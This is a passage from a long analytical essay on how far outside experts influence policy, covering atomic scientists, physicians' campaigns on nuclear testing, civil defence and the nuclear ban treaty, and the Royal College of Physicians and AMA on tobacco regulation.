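In the report that Langosco summarizes, Burja and Lerangis argue from the failures of Bohr and Szilard that only the people who make decisions can "reliably affect" them. They say expertise, prestige, good arguments and access are not enough. Szilard had once hoped to create a class of such decision-makers. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes his plan to select promising teenagers and train them to work together on humanity's largest problems.

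Langosco accepts a weaker version, that people need to understand the institutions they want to influence, and applies it to AI researchers who worry about catastrophe. A commenter on Langosco's post replies that Bohr and Szilard failed because their task was very hard, and points to the Asilomar conference as a success by people with no more influence. Langosco grants the point and cites a study which found that better policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945 or 1946.

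The word "reliably" makes the claim hard to refute and not very useful, because even people with formal authority often lose. Most of the atomic energy commissioners opposed the hydrogen bomb, and Nixon could not get the missile defence he had first proposed. A few wartime failures are not enough evidence to settle the question. A fair test would compare scientists who campaign from outside government with similar scientists who take government jobs.

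A later case suggests that outsiders can succeed when governments already want a solution. The superpowers signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests in 1974 but disagreed about how to verify it. In the late 1980s a small group of American and Soviet physicists, including von Hippel, proposed that both countries measure each other's explosions using both disputed methods. The governments did so in 1988 and ratified the treaty in 1990. Gronlund credits these scientists with the ratification. They did solve the immediate problem, but by then both governments were looking for a solution, unlike Churchill in 1944.

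*Scientists and Politicians*, an essay from The Nuclear World, argues that scientists often do best by creating institutions that affect policy indirectly. Szilard eventually tried this in 1962, when he founded the Council for a Livable World, which raises money for congressional candidates who support arms control. That year it backed George McGovern, who won a Senate seat in South Dakota by 597 votes and later opposed Safeguard. The race was so close that the council's money may have decided it, but many other factors could have done so too.

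## Physicians and nuclear weapons

Since the 1950s, physicians have asked governments to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air, to admit that hospitals could not cope with a nuclear war, to cut their arsenals and finally to give them up. Physicians were not experts on the weapons, unlike the atomic scientists who lobbied in 1945 and 1946, but governments that planned to treat the casualties of a nuclear war needed their help.

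### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

A nuclear explosion above ground scatters radioactive material, including strontium-90, which rain washes onto pasture. Cows eat the grass and children drink the milk. The body handles strontium much as it handles calcium, so some of it ends up in growing bones and teeth, where its radiation can cause bone cancer and leukaemia.

Laucht (2017) writes in *Transnational Professional Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War in Britain* that several groups of scientists, along with Britain's Medical Association for the Prevention of War, warned about fallout during the 1950s. One of these groups, the Committee for Nuclear Information in St. Louis, asked parents to send in their children's milk teeth. A tooth keeps much of the strontium it took up while forming, so a tooth that falls out at six or seven records the child's exposure around birth. The physician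 Louise Reiss, the survey's first director, reported in *Science* in November 1961 that strontium levels had risen among children born in the early 1950s.

The survey's best-known finding is that children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. This finding cannot have influenced the 1963 test ban treaty, because the children born that year did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. The negotiators could have known only about the earlier, much smaller rise.

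Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), a campaign group that the cardiologist Bernard Lown and other Boston physicians founded in 1961, concentrated on nuclear war rather than testing. On May 31, 1962, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published several papers in which PSR members estimated the effects of a large nuclear attack on Massachusetts. They calculated that Boston would have about 1,700 injured people for every physician still able to work. A physician who worked twenty hours a day and spent ten minutes on each patient would need two weeks to see all 1,700 once. They concluded that doctors could not prepare for such a war and should help to prevent it. The papers came out five months before the Cuban missile crisis, although *Global Environmental Change*, a 2006 article for health workers, describes physicians' warnings from this time against the background of that crisis.

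The treaty's timing makes it hard to credit mainly to health evidence. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, when many people were already worried about fallout. They did not sign one until August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the leaders of both superpowers.

The health explanation and the diplomatic one fit the treaty's content equally well. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they release much less fallout. Each side could also detect atmospheric tests from a distance, while checking for underground tests seemed to require inspections on Soviet territory, and the governments could not agree on how many.

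The best evidence for the influence of health concerns is President Kennedy's television address of July 26, 1963. He listed relief from fallout second among four reasons for the treaty and spoke of children with leukaemia and bone cancer. He evidently thought this would help win support. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. Health evidence probably helped build support for a treaty that the crisis had made possible. Physicians deserve only part of the credit, since chemists, geneticists and dentists produced much of the evidence.

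The treaty reduced harm, because the three countries stopped testing above ground and strontium-90 in milk fell. IPPNW (2026) estimates the toll of all nuclear tests, more than 2,000 so far, at around one million extra cancer deaths. Such estimates multiply very small doses by billions of people, so they depend heavily on the hard-to-check assumption that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk.

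### Planning for the casualties

In 1980 the US Department of Defense asked civilian hospitals to set aside 50,000 beds for soldiers wounded in a large war overseas. Officials said they were planning for a conventional war. Physicians in Contra Costa County, California, refused to take part, as did doctors at some other hospitals, many of them members of Physicians for Social Responsibility. They argued that a war on that scale could easily become nuclear, and that pledging beds would encourage the belief that medicine could deal with the results.

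The refusals attracted publicity but did not stop the plan. American community hospitals had about a million beds, so the department needed only one in twenty. In 1984 the government made the scheme part of a broader National Disaster Medical System. The doctors could keep their own hospitals out, but officials could get the beds elsewhere, just as the weapons programmes could replace scientists who refused to work on them.

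The British government also needed doctors, because community physicians, who planned local health services, helped plan for nuclear war. The government's *Protect and Survive* campaign advised households on how to shelter from an attack, and a 1977 circular set out how the health services would operate during and after one. The Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons (MCANW), which British health workers founded in 1980, objected to both. In November 1982 it resolved that civil defence had "no significant effect in protecting the population from direct nuclear attack". It supported general disaster planning but defended its members' right to refuse, on grounds of conscience, to plan for nuclear war.

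The government dismissed MCANW's views, according to Laucht. The British Medical Association (BMA) was harder to dismiss because it is both the profession's main association and its union. In 1983 the BMA's Board of Science and Education published *The Medical Effects of Nuclear War*, which concluded that the health services could not cope with a nuclear attack. This medical finding contradicted the government's position.

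The report embarrassed the government, but there is little sign that it changed the plans. Local councils had more effect. In 1982 some twenty county councils refused to take part in a national civil defence exercise, Hard Rock, and the government called it off because it could not run the exercise without them. The following year it issued regulations requiring councils to plan for civil defence. Doctors never refused in large enough numbers to show whether the government would have given way or compelled them too.

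Refusing also carried a professional risk. At its 1982 congress, IPPNW, the international federation to which MCANW belonged, adopted a pledge written by its West German section. One clause defended physicians' right to refuse any training in war medicine. Critics took this to mean that signatories might also refuse to train for natural disasters, and some in West Germany wanted the authorities to revoke the signatories' licences.

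### What a profession can agree to say

BMA delegates debated the 1983 report at length before approving it. They then voted not to comment on government policy on making, testing and developing nuclear weapons, but also passed a resolution supporting a multilateral nuclear freeze. A year later they overturned their rule against political statements and called on all countries to move money from defence to health.

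MCANW was cautious too. In June 1983 its members decided not to endorse unilateral British disarmament because they feared losing colleagues who disagreed. They did, however, ask the government to cancel its purchase of Trident nuclear missiles and keep American cruise missiles out of Britain.

Laucht compares MCANW with the Atomic Scientists' Association (ASA), which 16 British scientists founded in 1946, and calls both examples of "transnational professional activism". The term refers to activism by professionals who form national groups out of a sense of professional duty, rely on their expertise, and work through cross-border networks.

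| | ASA | MCANW |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 1946–1959 | 1980–1992, when it merged into a broader group |
| Size | About 140 full and 500 associate members at its peak | About 3,500 members in 1985 |
| Who could join | Only atomic scientists, as full members | Any health worker or student, though physicians dominated |
| View of nuclear deterrence | Did not oppose it in principle | Rejected it |
| How it took positions | Unanimous agreement in its council | Two-thirds majorities |
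| Contacts abroad | Mainly Western scientists | Physicians in both blocs, through IPPNW |

The ASA's council included government loyalists and critics, so its unanimity rule made it hard to say anything controversial. Some of its officers also held government jobs, and it sent statements on contentious issues to the UK Atomic Energy Authority for approval before publishing them. When it restated the case for international control of nuclear energy in 1948, the *Economist* called the statement "platitudinous" and *Nature* called it "lamentably weak". An organization that stays united by saying very little is unlikely to persuade anyone.

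The physicians had an easier task, because they could agree on the medical facts and vote on the politics separately, as the BMA did in 1983. Separating the two probably helped them attract members, but it does not show they had more influence. Laucht does not try to measure either group's impact, and Britain bought Trident and accepted the cruise missiles anyway.

### Physicians on both sides of the Cold War

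Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov founded IPPNW in 1980. Chazov had treated the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and was a senior member of the Communist Party, so IPPNW could reach the top of the Soviet government. About 200 delegates from more than 30 countries attended its second congress, in Cambridge, England, in April 1982. That June, three American and three Soviet physicians discussed the effects of nuclear war on Soviet national television. IPPNW eventually had 135,000 members.

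The *Daily Express*, a British newspaper, described IPPNW as "a bogus organisation, doing more for Soviet propaganda than for peace". Critics had some grounds for suspicion. Soviet members usually needed their government's approval to attend meetings, and Chazov had signed a public letter in 1973 attacking the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. The letter caused a scandal when IPPNW won the Nobel peace prize in 1985. A freeze would also have suited the Soviet Union in 1983, since it had already deployed new medium-range missiles in Europe and NATO was only about to deploy its own.

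Horton (2015), in *Geopolitical Issues and Responsibilities of Medical and Scientific Journals*, quotes *The Lancet*'s reply at the time of the prize. The journal called the political implications of such campaigns "inescapable" and warned that the profession would lose influence if it flinched from anything that sounded political. This is a reasonable defence of physicians who enter politics, but it does not answer the charge that IPPNW served one side.

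IPPNW needed officials such as Chazov to reach the Soviet public, and it asked both superpowers for the same measures. The Soviet section was clearly not independent, but that does not show that Moscow decided what the Western sections asked for, and MCANW's members set its positions by vote. Western governments still faced more pressure than the Soviet government, because they had to worry about voters and it did not.

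IPPNW's best claim to have changed Soviet policy concerns nuclear testing. Lown had urged Soviet officials to stop testing unilaterally and challenge the United States to follow. In July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a moratorium from August 6, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, until the end of the year. Lown met him in December and asked him to extend it. Gorbachev did so several times, and the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987.

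Lown's memoir gives IPPNW much of the credit, and Gorbachev praised the physicians in his 1987 book *Perestroika*. Neither is strong evidence, since Lown was describing his own campaign and Gorbachev was trying to win over Western readers. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, draws on Soviet archives and interviews with officials, and gives some of the credit to IPPNW and other Western supporters of a test ban. His account is more convincing, although interviews with former officials share some of the weaknesses of memoirs.

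The first announcement is easy to explain without the physicians, because the Soviet government already favoured a test ban and a halt on the anniversary of Hiroshima was good publicity. These reasons don't explain the extensions as well, since the United States kept testing throughout and the delay was hurting the Soviet military. IPPNW probably helped a leader already inclined to stop testing to maintain the halt for longer. But it had no comparable access to the Reagan administration, which rejected the moratorium, so the result was a pause rather than a treaty.

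There is much less evidence for claims about physicians' influence on the Cold War as a whole. In *Reducing the risks of nuclear war*, Abbasi, Ali and colleagues (2023) write that health professionals "helped to end the Cold War arms race" and later that these professionals played "a decisive part". They cite the Nobel prize as recognition of this, but no evidence from the governments that made the decisions. Two of the co-authors worked with IPPNW.

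Meyer argues, more plausibly, that the wider freeze movement pushed Reagan to call nuclear war unwinnable, and that renewed arms control then gave Gorbachev more freedom to pursue reform. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap their medium-range land-based missiles, including those that MCANW had opposed. Physicians were a small part of the movement, which also included churches, city councils and millions of marchers. Even if Meyer is right, nobody has separated the physicians' contribution from the rest.

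### The World Court declines to answer

After the Cold War, IPPNW joined lawyers and peace campaigners in asking whether nuclear weapons were legal. With their encouragement, the World Health Organization (WHO) voted in 1993 to ask the International Court of Justice whether a country that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment.

In July 1996 the Court voted 11 to 3 not to answer WHO's question. It accepted that WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them, but decided that the legality of using the weapons was outside WHO's work, because the health effects would be the same whether or not their use was legal. WHO had lost a dispute over jurisdiction in almost exactly Abbott's sense.

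The Court did answer a similar question from the UN General Assembly. It held that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but that it could not reach a definite conclusion about their use by a country whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this point, and the president of the Court cast the deciding vote. Nuclear-armed governments say they would be most likely to use the weapons if their country's survival were at stake, so the opinion gave them little reason to change their plans.

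### The 2017 prohibition treaty

In 2007 IPPNW launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which grew into a coalition of hundreds of organizations. Its members argued that governments should ban nuclear weapons for their effects on people, as they had banned other weapons. Shetty and Raynova, in *Breakthrough or Breakpoint*, trace the treaty banning nuclear weapons to a diplomatic initiative on their humanitarian consequences. In 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to start negotiations. Abbasi and colleagues report that bodies including IPPNW, the World Medical Association and the International Council of Nurses presented health evidence before and during the talks.

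Negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. According to Exchange Monitor, 122 countries voted for it, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. Members promise never to develop, test, produce, possess or use nuclear weapons. ICAN received that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

In an interview for *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025), Ray Acheson, who took part in the campaign, said the treaty "wouldn't exist if it wasn't for ICAN's lobbying". Acheson had an interest in crediting the campaign, and sympathetic governments had their own reasons for wanting a ban. Still, IPPNW started the campaign a decade before the vote, and the negotiators adopted a version of what it had asked for. This is the clearest case of a physicians' group helping to create binding international law on nuclear weapons.

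The campaigners succeeded partly because they went ahead without the countries that had nuclear weapons. Those countries boycotted the talks, so nobody had to bargain with them over the text, which made the treaty easier to adopt. But their absence also made it much less useful for disarmament, because a treaty binds only its members, and nearly all of this treaty's members had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons.

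By December 2026, 75 countries had ratified the treaty and another 26 had signed it, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Membership has grown slowly from the 68 countries that Abbasi and colleagues counted in 2023.

The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on December 4, 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that member states adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for aid and clean-up. They challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" in the declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with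 Joint Declaration* (2026). They also urged nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control when adopting AI. Some IPPNW members have separately warned about AI.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. ICAN's Melissa Parke said it had influenced them anyway, pointing out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France had just expanded compensation for victims of its own tests. This is possible, but the timing alone is weak evidence. Neither measure affects either country's current weapons.

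The United States, Britain and France have not changed their position on nuclear weapons. They said in 2017 that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to" the treaty banning them, according to TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty*. The UK government has added that it would not accept any argument that the treaty creates customary international law binding on countries outside it. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that NATO's other members, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection, have also stayed out.

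Older forms of restraint are weakening at the same time. The last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026. The United States, Russia and China still refuse to ratify the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In late 2025, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

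Onderco concludes that the prohibition treaty has not led to any disarmament. Many of the campaigners Onderco's team interviewed still counted it as a success, because it changed how governments discuss nuclear weapons and brought in countries and victims ignored in earlier talks. American groups that work on agreements between nuclear powers were much more pessimistic, and two large foundations, Hewlett and MacArthur, have left the field for lack of measurable progress. The treaty could still make nuclear weapons less acceptable over several decades, but there is little sign of this so far in the policies of nuclear-armed countries.

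Physicians have also asked for smaller steps. Abbasi and colleagues called on nuclear-armed states to take their weapons off high alert, promise not to use them first, and rule out using them in current conflicts. Their editorial appeared in 137 journals. Matsubara (2023), in *Raising Our Voices against Nuclear War*, noted with dismay that none of them were Japanese. The requests are specific enough for a president to carry out by order, but neither the United States nor Russia appears to have adopted them.

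Physicians may soon have new evidence. The General Assembly has set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, and WHO's member states have told it to update its own assessment for the first time in more than thirty years. IPPNW has welcomed both studies. They will probably be most useful for questions like those of 1983, such as whether a government's plans for treating survivors are realistic. They are less likely to settle the argument over abolition, because supporters of deterrence can accept every medical finding and still believe that fear of these effects prevents nuclear war.

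## Physicians and tobacco

Physicians had a stronger claim to speak about cigarettes than about nuclear weapons, because smoking was killing their own patients. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, and a separate American team, linked smoking to lung cancer. The Royal College of Physicians of London, a professional association for hospital specialists, eventually asked the government for specific measures. The American Medical Association accepted $10 million from cigarette companies and opposed warning labels. Both associations later supported strict controls, but Britain took more than forty years to put the College's requests into law.

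### The College changes its mind

In November 1956 the gastroenterologist Francis Avery Jones asked the College's president, Lord Brain, for a public statement on smoking. Brain refused. He doubted that advising the public "should be a function of the College", according to the historian Berridge (2007) in *Medicine and the Public*.

Brain's successor, Robert Platt, wanted to modernize the profession, and George Godber, the deputy chief medical officer, brought him the issue of smoking. Godber was frustrated that the Ministry of Health was doing so little about it. Over lunch, he and Charles Fletcher, a chest physician who had made television programmes about surgery, agreed to approach Platt. In Haas's theory, officials ask experts for advice, but Godber was recruiting experts to put pressure on his own ministry.

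The College's committee met nine times between 1959 and 1961. It decided to leave out air pollution, partly because the topic might distract readers from the case against smoking. The College published *Smoking and Health* on March 7, 1962. The committee had considered other explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer, such as an inherited susceptibility, and found that none fitted the facts as well as the obvious one, that smoking causes the disease. It calculated that a 35-year-old man had a 1 in 23 chance of dying within ten years if he smoked heavily, and a 1 in 90 chance if he did not smoke.

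The College hired a public relations consultant and held its first press conference. When a reporter suggested that 1 in 23 was a small risk, Platt asked whether he would fly with an airline if 1 in 23 of its planes crashed. The College had wanted to print 5,000 copies but sold more than 33,000 in Britain by the autumn of 1963.

### Seven recommendations and forty-five years

The College proposed seven measures. The table shows what became of them, based on *Key dates in tobacco regulation* by Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) and the Royal College of Physicians' *Forty Fatal Years* (2002). The College founded ASH, a campaigning charity, in 1971.

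| Request in 1962 | First response | Binding UK law |
|---|---|---|
| More education about the hazards | A £50,000 campaign over three years | None needed; the government set up a national Health Education Council in 1968 |
| Tighter limits on sales to children | None, though selling to under-16s was already illegal | 1986 (all tobacco products), 1991 (no single cigarettes), 2007 (minimum age of 18) |
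| Limits on advertising | A voluntary code | 1965 (cigarettes on television), 2002 (most other advertising) |
| Less smoking in public places | Further study | 2006 in Scotland, 2007 in the rest of the UK |
| Higher tax on cigarettes | The Treasury refused | Later Budgets raised the tax, but cigarettes were about as affordable in 2002 as in the 1960s |
| Tar and nicotine figures for buyers | Officials rejected the idea | 1991, after a European directive |
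| Trials of clinics for people who want to stop | A few local trials | None needed; the National Health Service (NHS) built a national network from 1999 |

In May 1962 a minister told Parliament that departments were examining the recommendations "as a matter of urgency", according to Hansard (1962). By July the cabinet had agreed to little more than the £50,000 campaign. Tobacco companies had spent about £11 million on advertising in 1960.

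The College had support in government. Enoch Powell, the health minister, said it had demonstrated the link between smoking and lung cancer "authoritatively and crushingly". Lord Hailsham, who chaired the cabinet committee on smoking, also wanted action. But tobacco supplied 14% of tax revenue, and about 70% of men and 43% of women smoked. The Treasury argued that a higher tax would hurt the poor and lead to wage claims, and most ministers feared losing votes. Hailsham eventually assured the industry that it was "not the government's purpose to induce any catastrophic change in smoking habits".

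The College had a specific remedy, good access and no financial stake, but for several years it got almost nothing it asked for. Historians disagree about how much the companies contributed to this. Berridge finds that ministers called in the industry only after making the political decisions. David Pollock, a former director of ASH, describes health officials who repeatedly warned against offending the companies. Both can be right, since companies have less need to lobby when officials already raise the industry's objections.

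The Treasury's fear of losing revenue was probably misplaced. The Royal College of Physicians quotes a common estimate that a 10% rise in price reduces sales by about 4%. Smokers would then spend nearly 6% more than before (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). If the whole increase was tax, the government would have gained money while people smoked less.

For decades ministers preferred voluntary agreements, which the companies got around. After the 1965 ban on television advertising, they sponsored televised sport instead. A 1987 survey found that this gave them the equivalent of 700 half-minute commercials a year, almost all on the BBC, which carries no advertising. In 1994 Members of Parliament voted 227 to 17 in a procedural vote for a bill to ban tobacco advertising, but opponents proposed 108 amendments and the bill ran out of time. The UK Parliament passed the *Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act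 2002* eight years later, after a court challenge and after the government had missed its own timetable.

One of the delays, in printing tar figures on packets, probably did little harm. Smokers who switch to low-tar cigarettes tend to take deeper or more frequent puffs to get the same nicotine, so the figures misled them. The College had recommended the figures in 1962, when it correctly warned that smoking was dangerous, but in 2000 it called for an end to them.

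Some smokers cut back or quit before the law changed. Cigarette sales fell in 1962 for the first time in a decade. Doctors had begun quitting earlier, and about half of those who smoked gave up between 1951 and 1964. Lung cancer fell sharply among those who stopped.

### Why the College founded ASH

By 1971 the College had concluded that another report would not be enough. It published one, but also launched ASH with the support of about 75 organizations, according to ASH's *Our history*. Sir Richard Thompson, a later president, recalls in the Royal College of Physicians' *Fifty years since Smoking and health* (2012) that the College itself felt unable to campaign and lobby.

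ASH's first director was a physician, but in 1973 a professional activist, Mike Daube, replaced him. ASH then used tactics that a royal college could hardly use, such as giving a "Butt of the Month" award to cigarette advertisements and buying a single share in Rothmans to question the company's directors at the annual meeting. The College continued to publish evidence, and several of its officers sat on ASH's board. This arrangement let the College take part in the politics while keeping its reputation for caution. Britain's anti-nuclear physicians had a similar division of labour between the BMA and MCANW, but the BMA neither created nor controlled MCANW.

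### The AMA and the cigarette companies

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report that reached much the same conclusions as the College. The next month the six major American cigarette manufacturers offered the AMA $10 million for research on smoking. *Cigarette Producers Donate $10 Million to AMA Research* (1964), an article in a trade newspaper, described the offer as "No Strings Attached". The companies eventually paid $18 million for a collaboration that lasted 14 years.

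The AMA made 795 research grants with this money, and 247 of them (31%) went to members of its own committee or their institutions, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *After 14 Years, AMA Admits the Surgeon General Was Right After All*. This was a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the research was bad, since a committee of leading researchers would tend to come from the universities best placed to win grants.

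The companies gained from the research whatever it found, because they could call the link between smoking and disease an open question as long as the country's largest medical association was still investigating it. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes a strategy they had adopted in 1954, on the advice of a public relations firm, of funding science to amplify doubts about that link.

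On February 28, 1964, the AMA's executive vice-president, F.J.L. Blasingame, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which was considering compulsory warnings on cigarettes. He said that warnings were unlikely to do much for the public, because the hazards of excessive smoking had been "well-publicized for more than ten years and are common knowledge" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project). He sent the letter only a few weeks after the companies' offer, which is suspicious but does not prove that the money caused it.

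Some evidence supported Blasingame's defence. In a small British government survey in 1960, only one of the 154 people questioned, an elderly non-smoker, had not heard of the link between smoking and lung cancer. But the College drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It argued that because most adults had heard of the risk and remained unconvinced, the government had to show it was concerned. Blasingame treated having heard of a danger as the same as believing in it. His argument is also hard to reconcile with a $10 million research programme, unless the programme was meant only to find out how smoking caused disease and which substances in smoke were responsible.

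Despite the AMA's opposition, Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets in 1965, that smoking "may be hazardous". According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the industry reportedly accepted a weak label in return for a clause that stopped the commission and the states from requiring stronger ones. The AMA's opposition had made it easier for legislators to settle for a weak warning.

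Critics also suspected that the AMA opposed warning labels to keep the goodwill of Southern legislators, many of whom represented tobacco growers. The AMA needed their votes in its main political fight of 1964, against Medicare, the proposed public health insurance for older Americans. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on motive and timing, not on any known agreement. It also doesn't explain why the AMA continued its tobacco-funded research for years after President Johnson signed Medicare into law in July 1965, three days after the labelling act.

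The AMA published the results in July 1978 as *Tobacco and Health*. They broadly confirmed the Surgeon General's conclusions from 14 years earlier, and the *New York Daily News* reported them under the headline "AMA: Cigarets Damage Heart". This gives some support to the AMA's claim that the money came without conditions, since the tobacco companies had paid for findings that hurt them, although they had also gained 14 years of delay.

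In 1985 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for a ban on all tobacco advertising. Ten years later its journal published an analysis of leaked internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. In a 2017 statement, *AMA continues efforts to prevent tobacco use*, the AMA described itself as "a proud supporter of anti-tobacco efforts" for the last five decades, but in 1967 it was still distributing tobacco companies' money.

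The contrast with the AMA gives British medicine too much credit. The Medical Research Council, which funded Doll and Hill, accepted £250,000 from the tobacco industry in 1954. The Royal College of Physicians' committee used statistics from the industry and showed it the report before publication. The College also represented a smaller and more senior group than the AMA did, so the BMA would be a closer counterpart. And because Britain had had the NHS since 1948, the College was not fighting public health insurance at the same time, as the AMA was. An association engaged in a bigger political battle may neglect a public health problem even when its members understand the evidence.

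### What finally changed the law

As long as smoking seemed to harm only smokers, ministers could treat it as a private choice. In the early 1980s researchers began to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer in non-smokers. A British government committee estimated in 1988 that exposure raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 10% to 30%. In 2005 the *British Medical Journal* published an estimate that second-hand smoke at work killed 617 people a year in the UK, including 54 in pubs, restaurants and hotels.

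Smoking was killing about 100,000 people a year, so deaths from passive smoking at work added less than 1% to the total. They mattered more politically because a legislator who believed that adults may risk their own health could still want to protect bar staff. Deborah Arnott, then the head of ASH, writes in the Royal College of Physicians' 2012 volume that the College's figures on deaths from passive smoking were "key to reframing the debate". Arnott had worked closely with the College and had reason to praise it, but the argument about harm to others explains why Parliament restricted smoking in pubs after leaving smokers alone for decades.

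Smoking bans elsewhere also helped. New York City banned smoking in bars in 2003, and Ireland followed with a national ban in 2004, with 97% compliance. Scotland passed its own law in 2005. The British government's bill for England still exempted private clubs and pubs that did not serve food, but in a free vote in February 2006, members of Parliament removed the exemptions by 384 votes to 184. By then they could see that publicans would obey such a law, so it is hard to separate the effect of the medical evidence from that of the Irish example.

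Local bans were especially important in the United States, where Congress has never required all workplaces to be smoke-free and cities and states acted instead. In New Hampshire, researchers used a smoke-free workplace bill to test the effect of lobbying. Having many legislatures had helped home builders defeat sprinkler requirements, but it helped anti-smoking campaigners, because each successful ban made predictions that bans would ruin bars less believable.

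Lawyers did more than physicians to expose the tobacco industry. Cancer Research UK's *50 years of life saving tobacco control* (2014) reports that an American court order in the 1990s made millions of internal documents public. Some showed that British American Tobacco had known for at least twenty years that nicotine was addictive. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 American states more than $200 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on their advertising. The states' attorneys general, not the AMA, had sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, though their case depended on medical evidence.

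In Britain the documents mainly damaged the companies' credibility. A parliamentary committee that investigated the companies in 2000 concluded that their record of denial counted against any claim to scientific objectivity. They were still rich, but ministers had less reason to treat them as partners.

Campaigners had also found allies outside medicine. Environmental health officers called for smoke-free restaurants in 1987. That November a fire, probably started by a smoker's dropped match, killed 31 people at King's Cross station in London. London Underground then banned smoking throughout its network. As with boilers, a disaster quickly led to a rule, though the rule covered only one company's property.

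The World Health Organization's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and it came into force in February 2005 after 40 countries had ratified it. It commits governments to ban or restrict advertising, raise taxes and protect people from second-hand smoke. Arnott points out that these are largely the measures the College had proposed in 1962. Britain's advertising ban came before the treaty, so the treaty cannot explain it. The United States has never ratified the treaty and is not bound by it. The treaty probably made more difference in countries where health ministries were weak and needed an international commitment to cite.

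### How much credit physicians deserve

Berridge (2007) argues in *Smoking and the sea change in public health, 1945-2007* that physicians who began advising the public in the 1960s helped start a long cultural change, without which the smoking ban of 2007 would have been "quite unthinkable". On this account, physicians played a large part at first and a smaller one later, when politicians, charities and the public had taken up the cause.

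In *Golden Holocaust* (2011), the historian Robert Proctor blames the delay mainly on the tobacco companies' long campaign to create doubt. He says those who helped included researchers and medical bodies that took the companies' money. On this view, the profession deserves some blame as well as some credit. Neither historian estimates the physicians' share.

The College's best claim to influence is over the content of the laws. It proposed most of the main measures decades before Parliament adopted them, while the Surgeon General's committee in 1964 set out the evidence without recommending particular laws. But advertising bans and cigarette taxes are fairly obvious ideas, and others might well have proposed them. The timing of the laws owed more to second-hand smoke, changes of government and the shrinking number of voters who smoked than to the College.

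Estimating how many lives physicians saved is harder still. Clive Bates, then ASH's director, estimated in *Forty Fatal Years* that the decline in British smoking since 1962 had prevented about 1.6 million deaths. He multiplied 300 million person-years without smoking by 15 cigarettes a day to get about 1.6 trillion cigarettes, and assumed one death for every million. His estimate covers the whole decline, whatever caused it. Sir George Alberti, the College's president in 2002, thought most of the decline came from people acting on health messages and their own doctors' advice, and some from legislation. If he was right, physicians may have done as much good by advising patients as by influencing legislation.

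### Bans for the next generation

In 2022 New Zealand became the first country to pass a law under which people born after a certain date could never legally buy tobacco. It covered anyone born on or after January 1, 2009. The Labour government also planned to remove nearly all the nicotine from cigarettes and close about nine in ten tobacco outlets. A new coalition government repealed these measures in February 2024, before any took effect. Public health researchers and medical colleges objected. The new finance minister had said that tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. The British Treasury had similarly worried about losing tobacco revenue in 1962.

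Britain copied New Zealand's plan to raise the legal age for buying tobacco by a year every year while New Zealand was abandoning it. *Smoking and health 2021*, a report by the Royal College of Physicians, had recommended a higher age, but the proposal for annual increases came from a review that the government had commissioned from Javed Khan, a former head of a children's charity. The Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, adopted the proposal in October 2023. His bill lapsed when he called an election, but the Labour government that followed introduced its own version.

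The bill became law on April 29, 2026 (Partridge, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, Association of Directors of Public Health, 2026). ASH's *The Tobacco and Vapes Act* credits strong support from the public and the health community. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, had argued for the policy in public, whereas Godber had worked behind the scenes.

Medical bodies supported the bans in both New Zealand and Britain, so their support cannot explain why only Britain's survived. The position of the main opposition party is a better explanation. New Zealand's National Party had voted against the original law and then won power. In Britain, the leaders of both main parties had backed a ban before the 2024 election, so the change of government did not threaten it.

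From the start of 2027, shops across the UK must stop selling tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, updated November 2026). Hardly anyone will notice at first, because the oldest people covered turn 18 as it takes effect and could not legally have bought cigarettes before. By 2037 the law will cover everyone under 28. Smoking usually takes decades to kill, so most of the lives the law might save would otherwise be lost decades from now, and a future Parliament could repeal it before then.

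## Physicians and climate policy

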